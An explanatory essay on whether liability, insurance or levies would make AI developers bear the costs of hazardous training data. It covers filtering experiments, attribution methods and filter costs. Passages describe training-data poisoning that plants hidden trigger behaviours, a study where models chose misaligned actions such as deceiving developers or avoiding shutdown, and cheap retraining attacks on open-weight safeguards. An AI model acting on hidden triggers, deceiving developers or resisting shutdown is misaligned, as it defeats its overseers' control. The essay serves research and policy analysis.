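# Would liability or levies make AI developers pay for the hazards of uncurated training data?

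## What are uncurated training data, and who bears the cost of their hazards?

Large AI models learn from enormous collections of text and images, mostly copied from the public web. The collection a model first learns from, before its developer tunes it for use, is called the pretraining corpus. Training data are uncurated to the extent that nobody has checked them for dangerous, illegal or otherwise unsafe content. Large developers discard most of the web before training, but mainly because it is repetitive or badly written, and a good deal of hazardous material is neither. Some of the resulting harm falls on people who never used the model, which is the usual argument for making developers pay through liability in court, compulsory insurance or a levy.

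### How developers assemble a corpus

Collecting training data starts with crawlers, programs that follow links across the web and save a copy of each page, usually without asking or paying whoever wrote it. The non-profit Common Crawl gives away a huge archive of these copies. Developers add crawls of their own or from commercial suppliers, plus books, scientific papers and computer code. They then clean the data, a step that the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes as a set of rough rules meant to reduce the effect of "harmful, private, or copyrighted content". This describes the intention fairly, but the steps that remove the most text have a different purpose.

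Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one corpus in unusual detail. Beam is an open-weight language model, meaning that anyone can download its learned parameters, run it and alter it. The company began with 245 billion web pages, and deleting exact copies left 97 billion. After it set most non-English pages aside, the rest came to 111.0 trillion tokens, the units of text that a language model processes, each about three quarters of an English word on average. Removing near-copies cut that to 52.7 trillion, and simple rules about things like document length cut it to 19.5 trillion. Filtering with classifiers, small models that score each page for quality, left 9.7 trillion, less than a tenth of the 111.0 trillion.

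The same account devotes one paragraph to safety filtering, which means finding and removing hazardous material before training. Reflection AI filtered out "not safe for work" content, which mostly means pornography, and removed sensitive personal information. It also counts removing duplicates as a safety measure, because a model is more likely to memorize repeated text. The company plans to add detection tailored to individual harms in future training, so Beam's corpus presumably had no filter aimed at, say, weapons research.

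Beam then went through midtraining on a further 950 billion tokens, which the company chose and partly rewrote to strengthen science, coding and work with long documents. The last stage was post-training, in which a developer shows the model examples of good answers and then rewards it for good attempts at tasks. Developers also use this stage to teach a model to refuse harmful requests. Beam refuses or deflects 88.9% of them in Reflection AI's own tests. None of this changes the corpus. A developer worried about a hazard can remove it from the data, or leave it there and train the model not to show it.

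### Three meanings of "curation"

Curating data can mean selecting for quality, filtering for safety, or securing permission. Selecting for quality means keeping the text from which a model learns best. A corpus made only of material that is free to use, or whose owners have agreed to its use, is called a licensed corpus.

Selecting for quality pays for itself by reducing the computing power needed for training. When Reflection AI compared its own quality classifier with a widely used public one, it found that a model trained on data selected by the public classifier would need about 1.35 times as much computing power to predict general web text equally well. The other two jobs bring no such obvious saving, so a developer has to choose to do them. Some developers do run safety filtering as a separate step. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a language model trained on 20.7 trillion tokens,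 whose developers added a classifier just for content that their policy prohibits. *From Data to Device* (2026) describes a cruder method used for a small German phone model, whose developers skipped every web address on a public blocklist of pornography, malware, phishing and fake-news sites.

A high-quality corpus can still be hazardous. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to label a million pages from raw Common Crawl and a million from FineWeb, a public corpus that filters Common Crawl for quality. They counted a page as toxic if it promoted harm or gave instructions for it, but not if it merely discussed a harmful subject, as advice on preventing suicide does. Toxic pages made up 4.1% of the raw crawl and 3.9% of FineWeb. Sexual material fell from 2.2% to 0.9%, but every other category rose, and pages promoting self-harm went from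 0.9% to 1.6%. The self-harm figure is the least reliable, because when experts checked a sample, only 59% of the pages the model had flagged as toxic on that subject deserved the label. Even if part of the rise is noise, there is little sign that quality filtering removes these pages, since a page on extreme dieting can still be fluent.

Text that anyone may use can also be hazardous. Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Toxicity of the Commons*, examined Common Corpus, a large collection of public-domain text, much of it from 18th- and 19th-century books and newspapers. Some of it reflects the racism, sexism and violence of its time. For each kind of discrimination, generally fewer than 5% of passages showed any bias. But an existing filter built for web pages performed poorly on the old texts and tended to treat capital letters as a sign of toxicity.

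Licensed text seems to contain less private data. *The German Commons* (2025) describes a corpus of 154 billion tokens of openly licensed German text. The final check for personal information and licence problems removed only 0.08% of the material, probably because most of the corpus is public-domain newspapers and cultural works, and very little comes from the web.

A developer may also have taken a well-written, harmless news report without permission. Newspapers have sued OpenAI over this. The dispute over paying authors is therefore largely separate from the dispute over hazards, since paying every author in a corpus would not by itself remove any dangerous pages.

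### The hazards, and the people they hurt

**Dangerous technical knowledge.** The standard example is biology. Training a model on data that link a virus's genes to traits such as transmissibility could make dangerous pathogens easier to design, according to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026). *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested whether removing documents on biological threats from the training data keeps a language model from learning this kind of information. The harm could fall on society at large. The developer would see almost no sign of the hazard in its sales, because a laboratory customer may well prefer the model that knows more virology. An attack would damage the developer's reputation if anyone could trace it to the model.

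Developers show some concern about this. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards after testing could not rule out that the models would help novices build biological weapons. But a company can add safeguards at release without removing anything from the training data.

**Sexual images of children.** In 2025 Amazon found hundreds of thousands of items of suspected child sexual abuse material in data it had gathered for training. The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reports that the company removed them before training and that its deliberately broad scan also produced many false positives. The people hurt are outsiders, both the children in the images and other children whose ordinary photographs a model might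 learn to sexualize.

Two lawsuits show how remote these victims can be from the developer's customers. CyberScoop's *Former sexual abuse victims say Grok used their images, videos* reports that survivors sued Elon Musk's company xAI in 2026, alleging that it had trained its Grok model on recordings of their abuse. The law firm Lieff Cabraser has brought a separate case that also names Stability AI. It alleges that the company trained open-weight models on such images and that other firms then built "nudify" apps on them, so the apps' users need never have dealt with Stability AI. These are allegations, but a developer has more to fear from publicity about this harm than about any other harm to outsiders, because almost everyone is revolted by it.

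**Private data.** A model may memorize someone's home address and medical history from an old forum page and repeat them to a stranger. The person harmed is usually not a customer and may never find out, and the stranger has no reason to complain. The leak therefore hardly affects the developer's sales, and it damages the developer's reputation only if a journalist or researcher demonstrates it. *Agentic Large Language Models* notes that removing duplicates from the training data lowers the risk. Developers already do this to avoid training repeatedly on the same text, so people with private data online get some protection.

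**Deliberately planted documents.** Some website owners use a tool called Nepenthes, which traps crawlers in a maze of machine-generated nonsense. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) traces 53 pages of one such maze into Common Crawl's 2025 archives and one of them into FineWeb, whose language filter scored the gibberish as English with a confidence of 0.985. One page of nonsense among billions is harmless, but a malicious author could use the same route to plant plausible falsehoods, or text designed to make a model misbehave when it meets a certain phrase. The first person harmed would often be a paying user, who gets a wrong answer or insecure code. If users notice, developers should therefore feel this loss through sales more than any other on the list.

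**Material that teaches unsafe behaviour.** A model can learn ways of responding from its training data as well as facts. The pages that Mendu and colleagues classed as toxic include sites that romanticize suicide and communities that encourage anorexia. The researchers also show Qwen2, a language model, answering a question about self-harm with usable suggestions despite its safety training. The harm is likely to fall first on the user, who may or may not be a paying customer, and then on the user's family. Such cases make the news, which hurts the developer too, but the many milder cases are much less likely to affect it.

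### Externalities, and the filtering that developers do anyway

Economists call a cost an externality when it falls on people who are not party to the activity that causes it, and whoever causes it does not pay. To internalize such a cost is to bear it oneself, and so to count it when deciding what to do. Suppose, for example, that removing a batch of pages would cost a developer $1 million and prevent $5 million of expected harm, of which the developer would have borne $400,000 through lost customers and bad press. A developer that considers only its own accounts leaves the pages in, because removing them would mean spending $1 million to save $400,000. The other $4.6 million is the externality. If the developer had to pay that too, removing the pages would cost it less than leaving them in.

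Harm to a paying user differs somewhat from harm to a third party, because the user agreed to the deal and can in principle switch to another model. The risk of losing users gives the developer a reason to fix a defect only if users can tell which model has it, and they mostly cannot inspect the training data.

Experts see the same gap across AI risks in general. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 specialists about 24 kinds of risk over three rounds. The panel judged users and the general public the most vulnerable, and developers and governance bodies the most responsible for acting, a result the paper describes as "misaligned incentives". These are opinions about AI as a whole, so they are weak evidence of how large the gap is for any one hazard in a corpus.

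Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic all told Bloomberg that they already search training data for child abuse material, The Star reports, and Thorn, a non-profit that supplies detection tools, has seen many more requests for help with cleaning datasets. The check is fairly mechanical. Software computes a digital fingerprint of each file and compares it with a database of known abuse images. No comparable list exists for planted falsehoods or dangerous biology. Any charge on developers should be credited only with the filtering it adds to what they would have done anyway.

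Concern for reputation can also discourage developers from looking for hazards in their data. Amazon reported the abuse images it found in training data to NCMEC, the US clearinghouse for such reports, on a form with a single tick-box for "Generative AI". For months the press and politicians took the figures as evidence of a flood of AI-made abuse images. Riana Pfefferkorn, in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, points out that none of Amazon's 380,000 reports from the first half of 2025 concerned AI-made images; all of them came from scanning training data. Amazon deserved part of the criticism, because its reports gave investigators almost no usable information. But the company that reported by far the most looked like the worst offender, so a rival might reasonably decide to search its own data less thoroughly.

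Liability, compulsory insurance and levies would each make the developer bear some of the cost it currently avoids, but it might not respond by cleaning its data. It might instead train the model to refuse more requests, screen the answers, raise its prices or simply pay. Some of these responses are weaker for open-weight models. Arnett and colleagues observe that once people have downloaded such a model, its developer cannot put a filter between the model and its users. A developer that owes the same sum whatever it trains on also has no new reason to remove any data, though the money may help victims. The question is therefore whether making developers pay for harm would change what they train on, and which kind of charge would do so.

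## How much harm comes from what is in the corpus?

A charge on hazardous data works well only if it roughly matches the marginal harm, which is the extra harm expected from adding a little more hazardous material to the corpus. Developers will keep pages that do more harm than they are worth if the charge is much too low, and spend more on cleaning than it is worth if the charge is much too high. A model's total harm is a poor substitute for marginal harm, because much of it might remain after the developer had cleaned the data.

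Few researchers have measured marginal harm. *No Safe Dose* (Friedrich, Helff and colleagues, 2026) explains that companies keep their training data secret, and that their models differ in so many other ways that comparing two of them reveals little about the data. Controlled experiments avoid this problem but need a separate training run for every version of the corpus. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) needed about 20,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips for each version of a fairly small language model. Studying large finished models takes less computing, but *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) explains that such studies can rarely tell whether a model memorized a sentence because the sentence is simple or because it appeared often.

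Even the best of these experiments only count bad outputs. To set a price on the harm, someone would also have to estimate how many of those outputs hurt anyone, and how badly.

### One model trained on several corpora

Friedrich and colleagues trained the same text-to-image model repeatedly, changing only the training images. They began with 7.94 million machine-generated images from three public collections. A classifier called LlavaGuard flagged about 96,000 of these, or 1.2%, as unsafe in nine categories, including nudity, violence, weapons, hate and self-harm. The researchers left the flagged images in one corpus, removed them from another, and duplicated them in two more to raise their share to 5% and 9.6%. Each trained model then generated 10,000 images, 1,000 from ordinary prompts and 9,000 from adversarial prompts, meaning ones that invited an unsafe picture.

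The table gives the percentage of outputs that LlavaGuard judged unsafe. The last column gives this percentage for the same models after further tuning on a small set of attractive, harmless pictures.

| Unsafe share of corpus | All prompts | Ordinary prompts | Adversarial prompts | All prompts, after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% | 1.2% | 18.3% | 25.3% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% | 0.9% | 22.8% | 26.6% |
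| 5% | 25.5% | 1.0% | 28.2% | 29.9% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% | 0.5% | 29.2% | 32.2% |

Because LlavaGuard had both sorted the training images and judged the outputs, the researchers also ran three other classifiers over the outputs. The cleanest model's unsafe rate ranged from 9.2% to 19.3% across the four classifiers, but all four showed the same pattern from one corpus to the next. The finding that the rate rises is therefore fairly solid, but the rate itself depends on how "unsafe" is defined, which would make a charge per unsafe output hard to set.

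Nearly all of the effect of unsafe training images depends on adversarial prompts. Ordinary prompts produced about 1% unsafe images whatever was in the corpus, which is roughly the classifier's error rate. Ordinary customers would never notice the difference, so they give the developer no reason to clean the corpus. The harm also depends on how many people try to get unsafe images. If one request in 100 is adversarial, removing the 1.2% of training images that are unsafe would prevent about 450 unsafe outputs per million requests. If only one request in 10,000 is adversarial, it would prevent about five.

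The researchers also tested whether the unsafe rate depends on the share of unsafe images in the corpus or on their number. A corpus of 1 million images with the same 1.2% share gave an unsafe rate of 21.5%, statistically indistinguishable from the 20.6% of the full corpus. But putting all 96,000 unsafe images into a corpus of 1 million raised the share to 9.6% and the unsafe rate to 26.2%. Training for twice as long on a corpus with a 0.6% share barely changed the result. So the unsafe rate seems to depend on the share rather than the number, at least in corpora of a million images or more (with only 100,000 images, the 1.2% share gave 23.5%). A developer could therefore lower the unsafe rate by adding clean images as well as by removing unsafe ones, and a count of unsafe images is of little use without the size of the corpus.

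Removing every image that LlavaGuard flagged still left 16.6% of outputs unsafe. Images it missed seem to explain only a small part of this, because the rate was still 13.6% when the researchers kept only images that all four classifiers had passed. The machine-generated images in the corpus don't explain it either, since a model trained on 1.5 million real photographs that LlavaGuard had passed produced 23.1% unsafe outputs, more than a model trained on the original corpus with its unsafe images left in. The most likely explanation is that the model can compose an unsafe picture from harmless parts.

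At the original 1.2%, the unsafe images account for 4.0 of the 20.6 points, or about a fifth. Someone suing over one unsafe picture would have trouble showing that filtering would have prevented it. The researchers got a larger improvement by changing the text encoder, the component that turns a prompt into numbers for the image model. An encoder trained to drop unsafe concepts cut the rate to 13.0% on the unfiltered corpus and to 9.6% on the filtered one. A developer that had to pay for unsafe outputs might sensibly change the encoder first and leave the data alone.

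### What partial cleaning achieves

Unsafe outputs rise by 4.0 points as contamination increases from 0% to 1.2%, or about 3.3 points for each point of contamination. The rate falls to about 1.3 between 1.2% and 5%, and to about 0.2 between 5% and 9.6%, where 4.6 more points of contamination add only 0.9 points of unsafe output.

A developer that starts at 9.6% and removes half of its unsafe images would therefore see almost no improvement, and might conclude that filtering does not work. Most of the benefit comes from the later rounds of cleaning, and removing the last 1.2% alone improves the result by 4.0 points. A charge that followed this curve would give a developer reason to clean either nearly everything or almost nothing. No single levy rate would match the marginal harm in both a dirty corpus and a clean one.

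The researchers summarize the flattening with a standard saturation formula. If p is the unsafe percentage of the corpus, the estimated unsafe percentage of outputs is 16.6 + 10.6 × p^1.16 / (1.2^1.16 + p^1.16). This implies a ceiling of about 27%, with half of the possible increase reached when 1.2% of the corpus is unsafe. For a large corpus at that level, the formula predicts 21.9% unsafe outputs, but the researchers measured 20.6%. The prediction is too high because they also fitted the formula to their smaller corpora.

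There are reasons to treat these slopes with caution. All the dirtier corpora draw on the same 96,000 unsafe images, so the curve may flatten partly because the model has little left to learn from seeing them again. A model trained on 800,000 different unsafe images might behave worse. The average also hides large differences between kinds of image. Weapons made up 37.5% of the unsafe images but added only 0.8 points at the original contamination level, while nudity made up 27.9% and added 1.8. Hate and self-harm showed no clear relationship with contamination. The researchers could not legally test images of child abuse, the hazard developers have most reason to fear, so the curve does not cover it.

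The biggest doubt comes from later tuning. The researchers trained each model further on about 3,000 images chosen for their looks, all of which the four classifiers rated safe. Every model became less safe, perhaps because it got better at producing realistic pictures of any kind. Unsafe output rose most, by 8.7 points, in the cleanest full-size model, whose lead over the 1.2% model shrank from 4.0 points to 1.3, not far above sampling noise. Recomputing the slopes from the tuned models gives about 1.1, 0.9 and 0.5 points of unsafe output per point of contamination. That is much closer to a straight line, and it mostly removes the case for cleaning everything or nothing. Since developers almost always tune a model before releasing it, the slopes after tuning are probably the better guide, though they rest on one small tuning set.

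### Hazards in text follow other curves

Dilution reduces the harm from private information, somewhat as it does with the unsafe images. Wei and colleagues inserted the same biographies, book passages and other texts into corpora of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens, and models trained on the larger corpus memorized them less well. When the text appeared only in the first quarter of training, the finished model had forgotten it. The same page can therefore be a privacy risk in one training run and nearly harmless in another.

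Recall of facts can also depend on whether their share of the training data passes a threshold. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text. A model with 410 million parameters recalled almost none of the facts when biographies made up 30% of the mixture or less, and about 80% of them at 40%. Much longer training barely helped below the threshold. The researchers' explanation is that a model has limited capacity and training uses it where it reduces errors most, so a rare body of facts may not be learned at all.

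If dangerous technical knowledge worked this way, partial cleaning could be very effective by pushing its share of the corpus below the threshold, the reverse of what the image curve suggests. But the threshold falls as models grow. The largest commercial models have far more capacity than the ones in this experiment, so a share too small for a small model to learn from might be enough for them.

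For abusive language, even the direction of the effect is uncertain. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) added posts from the abusive forum 4chan to a clean corpus. On a toxicity scale from 0 to 100, a small model trained only on clean text scored 41.4, and one with 10% of its data from 4chan scored 49.5. Training both to prefer harmless answers lowered the clean model's score to 38.9 and the other's to 27.5. Apparently the second model had formed a clearer internal representation of toxicity, which made it easier to suppress. With another common tuning method, the 4chan model's advantage was much smaller, at 37.6 against 39.3 for the clean model. So adding such text can reduce the harm from a model that its developer tunes well, while increasing the harm to anyone who uses the untuned version.

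Tice and colleagues found something similar with text about AI systems. They had language models choose between two actions in invented scenarios, where one action was misaligned, such as deceiving the developers or avoiding shutdown. A model trained on an ordinary corpus chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Filtering out most discussion of AI, about 9% of the corpus, reduced this to 31%. Adding documents in which AI systems misbehave, equal to about 1% of the corpus, raised it to 51%, but made no difference on questions those documents did not cover. After the usual tuning, the model trained on the added documents did better than the one trained on the ordinary corpus.

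Adding about 1% of documents in which AI systems behave well cut the rate from 45% to 9%, far more than filtering did. A charge on hazardous material would not reward a developer for this, because all of that material is still in the corpus.

### Planted documents

Dilution protects much less against documents planted on purpose. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities found that the number of planted documents needed to give a language model a hidden behaviour stays nearly constant however large the corpus is. Their largest model was just as vulnerable as their smallest, despite having trained on more than 20 times as much clean data.

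Anthropic cautions that the team tested simple, low-stakes behaviours, and that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour. If it does hold, a price per document makes little sense for this hazard, because the first few planted documents do nothing, the ones that bring the total up to the necessary number do nearly all the damage, and any beyond that add little. A filter that catches 90% of them could stop the attack or have no effect on it, depending on how many the attacker planted. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) showed that adding clean data can even strengthen the effect of bad data during later tuning.

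### Tracing an output back to its training data

Everything so far concerns groups of documents and average rates. To bill a developer for a particular document, or blame that document for a particular injury, someone would have to trace an output back to individual training examples.

The most direct method is to retrain the model without the suspect data and compare the results. Friedrich and colleagues did this for unsafe images as a group. The method can't work for a single page, because every page would need its own training run and the effect would be too small to distinguish from random variation. When they repeated a run with a different random starting point, the unsafe rate moved by up to 0.4 points, surely far more than one image in 8 million contributes.

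Influence functions avoid the retraining. They compare the gradient for each training example with the gradient for the output in question. A gradient describes how learning from a piece of text would change the model's parameters. If the two changes are similar, the example probably made the output more likely. The score is −g(output) · H⁻¹ · g(example), where g is the gradient and H is a matrix describing how the model's error curves as its parameters change. A negative score means that giving the example slightly more weight would have reduced the model's error on that output, making the output more likely. H is too big to compute exactly for a large model, so practical versions approximate it.

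The computing problem has eased. In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran several such methods on models with up to 110 billion parameters using only four Nvidia H200 chips. But each test run scored just 512 passages of 512 tokens, or about 262,000 tokens. Scoring the 9.7 trillion tokens left after Reflection AI filtered its web crawl for Beam would take about 37 million such runs. Storing the gradients would let many questions reuse that computation, but somebody would still have to do it once.

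A third method, Data Shapley, comes closest to the ordinary idea of a share of blame. It measures how much an example changes the result when added to different subsets of the other data, then averages those changes so that the shares add up to the total effect. Even 20 documents have more than a million possible subsets, so researchers have to approximate this method too when the dataset is large.

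Cheaper computing would not settle whom to blame, because the methods for tracing an output to training data give different results. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 of them on five tasks and seven models. Some used gradients, others used the model's internal states, and others looked for similar wording or meaning. Methods of the same type agreed moderately well about which examples mattered, but agreement between types was low and varied with the task. So two experts using respectable methods could blame different documents for the same output.

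The scores also measure something narrower than what a court would need to know. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) points out that an estimate of the effect of giving a document slightly more weight does not carry over to removing it altogether, or the reverse. Adding up the scores of single documents also does not give the effect of the group. If a hundred pages all contain the same dangerous instructions, removing any one of them changes nothing, so each page appears harmless even though the model learned the instructions from them collectively.

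Matlin and colleagues describe an experiment in which this kind of tracing failed. Researchers scored every document in a corpus for its contribution to a small model's toxic output, then dropped the worst 10%. Toxicity fell by 10% at most. Dropping half of the corpus cut toxicity by a third but made the model noticeably worse at predicting text. The researchers did much better by working with individual words. Some documents had scored badly only because they shared common words with toxic text, or contained one odd word in a harmless passage. After correcting for this, the researchers discouraged the model from learning roughly 2% of the tokens, and toxicity fell at least fourfold, which suggests that a whole document may be the wrong unit for assigning blame.

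Even a correct influence score may point to an unexpected page. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports that the examples that most influence a model's answer are not always the ones that state the relevant fact, although the two overlap more in larger models. If the page most responsible for a dangerous answer contains nothing dangerous, a careful developer would have had no reason to remove it.

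## What does removing hazardous material cost, and what ability is lost?

Removing hazardous pages takes computing power to run a filter and expert time to define what it should look for. The filter also removes useful pages by mistake, and the developer may lose sales if customers wanted information the model can no longer provide. Researchers have measured the computing cost carefully, and it is usually the smallest of these costs. They know much less about lost sales, which may matter most to a developer deciding whether to filter.

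### A filter for dangerous biology

*Deep Ignorance*, by Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues at the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, describes the best-documented safety filter. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens from English web pages, then on 50 billion from a mixture with more science and more worked questions. They wanted the models to know as little as possible about subjects close to biological weapons, without reducing their other abilities.

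The team started with 24,453 scientific papers that experts had selected as relevant to biological threats. It gave about 15,000 of them to Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight language model from Meta, and asked for scientific terms that rarely appear in ordinary text. It then used the same model to remove terms that had no bearing on biological risk when read alone. The team also removed terms that were too common in harmless biology papers, which left 6,178 terms.

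A program then searched every document for these terms. This is simple text matching, so it runs on ordinary processors and costs very little. Documents with fewer than two of the terms stayed in the corpus without further checks. The other 8.42% of web documents went to ModernBERT, a classifier the team had trained on 198,184 labelled examples. The team removed those that scored above a cut-off.

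The researchers compared several versions of this filter. The strong filter has no classifier and deletes every document with two or more listed terms, so it removed the full 8.42% of web documents, or about 35 million. When the researchers added the classifier and set its cut-off at 0.5, the filter removed only 0.94%, or about 4 million.

The keyword list flags many harmless documents. It includes "coronaviruses", "inactivated vaccine" and "bioinformatics", and an ordinary article about vaccines could easily contain two such terms. On a set of documents with known labels, the list flagged 98% of the hazardous ones, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. More than a third of that test set was hazardous, a far higher share than on the web, so on a real crawl an even larger share of the flagged documents would probably be harmless.

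### What the filter cost

Filtering took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips, or 2,880 chip-hours, which would cost roughly $6,000 to $9,000 at a rental price of $2 to $3 per chip-hour. The researchers estimate that the version that applies the classifier to both the web pages and the final mixture uses 0.83% of the computation needed to train one model. The strong filter doesn't use the classifier.

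The 0.83% figure counts arithmetic operations, but filtering took a larger share of chip time. Training one model took about 15,632 chip-hours, and the filtering run used about 18% as many. The chips were presumably idle for much of that run while other parts of the system prepared the text. Better engineering could probably close most of this gap. A developer can also filter a corpus once and train many models on it.

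Building the filter took about 70% of the counted computation, mainly to have language models write and label practice documents. Running it over the whole corpus took only about 0.25% of the training computation. A developer that already has a suitable filter therefore needs much less computation than one that has to build one.

The chip bill doesn't include the cost of the expert labels. The 24,453 papers come from WMDP, a public research collection that also covers computer security and includes test questions. WMDP cost its creators more than $200,000 to make, over 20 times the chip bill, but *Deep Ignorance* could use it without paying for that work. A developer worried about a hazard that nobody has labelled would have to pay for the labels itself.

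The chip bill also excludes the cost of checking whether a filter works. The only sure way to check is to train a model on the filtered corpus and test it. At the same rental prices, that costs $31,000 to $47,000 for each version of the filter, even for a model this small. The project's computing contract for training cost $476,000, excluding salaries. Stella Biderman, one of the researchers, told Fortune (2025) that most academic and non-profit groups cannot afford such work, though companies like OpenAI and Anthropic can.

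| Cost | Size in *Deep Ignorance* | What makes it grow |
|---|---|---|
| Running the filter | 2,880 chip-hours, about $6,000 to $9,000 | A larger corpus |
| Expert labels | Over $200,000, paid by others | More hazards to cover |
| Training a model to test the filter | 15,632 chip-hours, about $31,000 to $47,000 each time | Larger models and more versions of the filter |
| Useful documents removed | Over half of those the keyword list flagged in a test | A broader definition of the hazard |

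### What the filtered models lost

The team tested each model on multiple-choice questions about weapons-related biology, after removing those that other models could answer from the answer options alone. In a harder test, the model rated each option without seeing the others. Guessing would score 25% on either test. The general tests covered academic subjects, common sense and reading.

| Filter | Weapons-related biology, options shown | Weapons-related biology, options hidden | Academic subjects | Average of four general tests |
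|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Keywords only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Keywords for web pages, keywords and classifier for the final mixture | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Keywords and classifier throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |

All the filters lowered the model's score on the harder biology test to about the level of guessing. General scores barely changed. The keyword-only filter lowered the score on academic subjects by 1.7 points, and adding the classifier for the final mixture recovered nearly all of that. Two filtered models scored higher on average than the unfiltered one, but small differences between single training runs could be noise, so this isn't good evidence that filtering improves scores.

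A commercial developer might lose more than this, for two reasons. The academic test covers 57 subjects, only a few of them biological, so its average would hardly change even if the model became useless to a virologist. The team also made up for the deleted documents by training slightly longer on the rest. That works for general web text, which is plentiful, but a developer short of good scientific text might have to license more.

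The filter's main advantage is that it is hard to undo. Earlier safeguards for open-weight models usually fail within a few hundred steps of hostile retraining. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of papers about biological threats. Harmless retraining on Wikipedia text did not restore the filtered knowledge either, although it quickly disabled a rival safeguard added after training.

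This protection has limits too. The 10,000-step attack took about 17 hours on two chips, which an attacker could rent for around $100. *Deep Ignorance* acknowledges that 10,000 steps is not many and that a longer attack would cost little. The researchers think it would be harder to get good material to retrain on, which might cost tens of thousands of dollars and require an expert's help. If they are right, filtering deters an amateur much more than a well-funded group with its own biologists.

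### Removing words instead of whole pages

Deleting a whole document because of one bad passage wastes the rest of it. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tested removing individual tokens instead, on models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They tried to remove medical knowledge, as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, while preserving biology, the most closely related subject.

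The experiments tested two ways of removing a token. The milder version keeps medical words in the model's input but doesn't train the model to predict them. The stricter version also replaces each medical word in the input with a placeholder. It removed more medical knowledge but left gaps in the text.

The measure of the effect was how much computing power an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as badly as the filtered one. For the largest model, this was about one 7,000th of the computing power actually used with the stricter filter, and about one 30th with document filtering. Both kinds of filter became more effective as the models grew, which is encouraging for their use on much bigger models.

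Prediction improves slowly as computing power increases, so even a modest difference in prediction can correspond to a huge difference in computing. The 7,000-fold slowdown therefore doesn't mean that the model knew 7,000 times less medicine. On two sets of medical exam questions, the document-filtered and token-filtered models all scored close to chance. The advantage of token filtering was clearer when the models had to write their own answers to health questions. The token-filtered models' answers were at least ten times less correct than the unfiltered model's, and document filtering had a milder effect.

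Token filtering slightly lowered scores on biology and had no noticeable effect on other subjects. Rathi and Radford also varied the share of tokens the filters removed, from 3% to 50%, using models with 521 million parameters. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering consistently preserved more biology ability than document filtering. A developer with customers in a neighbouring field, such as biology here, would care most about this comparison.

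The method also needed much less expert labour. Rathi and Radford used a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of separate features, and had another model pick out about 600 that responded to medical content. They used these features to label a sample of text, which was enough to train a small, cheap classifier. Even a poor classifier could work if it was set to remove more text, but it would then also remove more harmless material.

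Surprisingly, token filtering made it easier to train models to refuse medical questions. After the same refusal training, a model with the stricter token filter refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and still answered ordinary questions. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones, which would annoy paying customers.

It is less clear how well this would work on a real hazard. Medicine is a large subject with a distinctive vocabulary, while the knowledge needed for a biological weapon is a small part of virology and looks much like the rest of it. Even the largest model tested was far smaller than commercial ones. The results are good evidence that finer filters waste less, but a developer couldn't use them to predict what it would lose by removing dangerous virology from a leading model.

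### What companies have tried

Anthropic's experiment produced a much smaller effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models with and without documents that a classifier had flagged as harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Filtering lowered the score on a test of harmful knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so filtering removed about a third of the model's score above chance (2.9 of 8.7 points). Scores on general knowledge, code and prose did not fall significantly.

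The experiment also showed how hard it is to choose a filter. Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents, so they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write harmful and harmless ones and tested six kinds of classifier on them. The best classifier used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but running it over the whole corpus would have cost too much, so they used a much smaller model that did almost as well on the test.

Chen and colleagues then used the expensive classifier to recheck the documents that the small one had flagged. The model trained on the resulting data had slightly more harmful knowledge than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that real web documents differ too much from the artificial ones used to rank the classifiers. A developer that relied on those rankings without doing the training runs might have paid more for a worse filter.

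Making the filter more aggressive mainly reduced performance in ordinary chemistry and biology. Some customers will pay for ability in these subjects, even if the loss barely changes scores on a general test.

OpenAI has also filtered the training data of a commercial model, though it has said less about the results. In a statement quoted by Fortune, the company said it filtered the data for gpt-oss, its 2025 open-weight model, for harmful content, especially hazardous biology, and reused work it had already done. According to *Deep Ignorance*, no large developer that mentions such filtering explains precisely what it removed, how much, or how it checked the result. Outsiders therefore can't tell what the filter cost OpenAI or how much knowledge it kept out of the model.

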